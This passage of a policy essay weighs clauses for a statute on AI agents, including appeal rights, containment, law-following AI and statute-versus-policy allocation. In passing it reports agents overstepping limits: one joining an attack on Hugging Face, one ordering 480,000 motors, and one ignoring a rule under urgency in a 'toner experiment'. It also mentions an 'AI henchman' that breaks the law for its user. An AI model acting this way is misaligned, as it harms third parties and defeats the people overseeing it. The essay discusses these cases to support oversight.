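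The draft has no clause about either. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a city whose agent decides applications for welfare payments. An applicant may not know that software decided the case or have any way to challenge the result. The draft would make the city answerable to a regulator, but it would give the applicant no right to an explanation or an appeal. Other laws may provide such a right in some countries. Where they don't, a statute covering agents that make decisions about people should add it as a ninth clause.

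The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which summarises a workshop held with Brookings, focuses on agents from different companies. It calls for automated containment that responds as fast as the agents act. A deployer could reconcile this with the draft's reliance on people by having software pause the agents and a person decide whether to restart them. The memo also proposes using liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward good behaviour. The draft lacks such incentives and would probably need them, since inspectors could visit only a small share of deployers.

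### Agents that obey the law themselves

All of these proposals place duties on people and companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would place legal duties on AI agents as well, without giving them rights. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when users tell them to. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that seems worth the risk.

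Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now read and reason about laws as written. They prefer the law to a developer's own values because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about their meaning. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on agency law, under which human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want.

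O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They are most confident in their proposal for agents that exercise government power, because officials and governments often have immunity from lawsuits. Such an agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before a government could use it. For other agents, they consider penalties after the event, such as making a company liable for deploying an agent that isn't designed to follow the law.

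Agents that follow the law would help with dangers that nobody anticipated when setting permissions. For example, an agent that reliably refused to commit crimes would not have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

But obeying the law would not have prevented the order for 480,000 motors, because buying too many motors is legal. Nor would it have lowered petrol prices in Germany, where the stations probably broke no law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains more generally that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI.

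O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, also report practical objections from a meeting of more than 40 scholars. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may not have meant some rules to apply so strictly. Developers would have to choose whether an agent follows a law's literal wording or its purpose, and millions of copies would then apply that choice. An agent might also refuse requests from men more often than from women because it had learned that men commit more violent crime.

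Reliability is also a concern, because the toner experiment showed how easily urgency can lead a model to ignore a rule it has read. Newer models may do better, but a government would need strong evidence before relying on an agent's judgement instead of outside controls.

Law-following is therefore best used to supplement limits on permissions. Government is a sensible place to start, because an agent that refuses an unlawful order protects people who may have little chance of winning in court afterwards. The draft could include this without placing a new duty on the agent itself. A statute could forbid public bodies from deploying an agent that has not passed a law-following test, and the schedule could set out the test.

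### Which clauses belong in a statute

A statute is most useful where an agent's mistakes would hurt people outside the organisation using it. The organisation's own policy can deal with losses it would bear itself, and can be far more detailed.

| Clause | In a statute | In an organisation's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The general definition and its exemptions | A list of the software that the organisation uses |
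| Responsibility | The deployer's duty to answer for its software | The names of the people in charge and their deputies |
| Permissions | A duty to set limits, including a total spending limit | The tools, data and budget for each agent |
| Approval | Actions that could seriously harm others | Actions that the organisation could not afford to get wrong |
| Oversight | A duty to test reviewers where the stakes are high | Workloads, planted errors and who may stop an agent |
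| Records | What to record and how long to keep it | Storage, formats and access |
| Reassessment | Changes that could increase the risk to others | Who checks each update before release |
| Reporting | What to report, and the power to demand other firms' records | Whom employees should tell, and how quickly |

A statute can require every firm to set a spending limit for its AI agents and have a senior person sign it, without fixing the amount. An inspector can check in minutes whether the limit exists and whether software enforces it. A manufacturer could still choose €50,000 or €150,000, and change the figure when motor prices rise.

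The reporting clause needs a statute most, because a company can tell its own staff to report problems but can't make a competitor hand over its records. The permissions clause needs one least, because a company can limit its own agents at once and usually saves money by doing so. The oversight clause is the hardest to assign to either a statute or company policy. A company knows its reviewers' work best, but it gains from letting them approve requests quickly. For agents that decide on housing, credit or welfare, the statute should let someone outside the company choose the planted errors.
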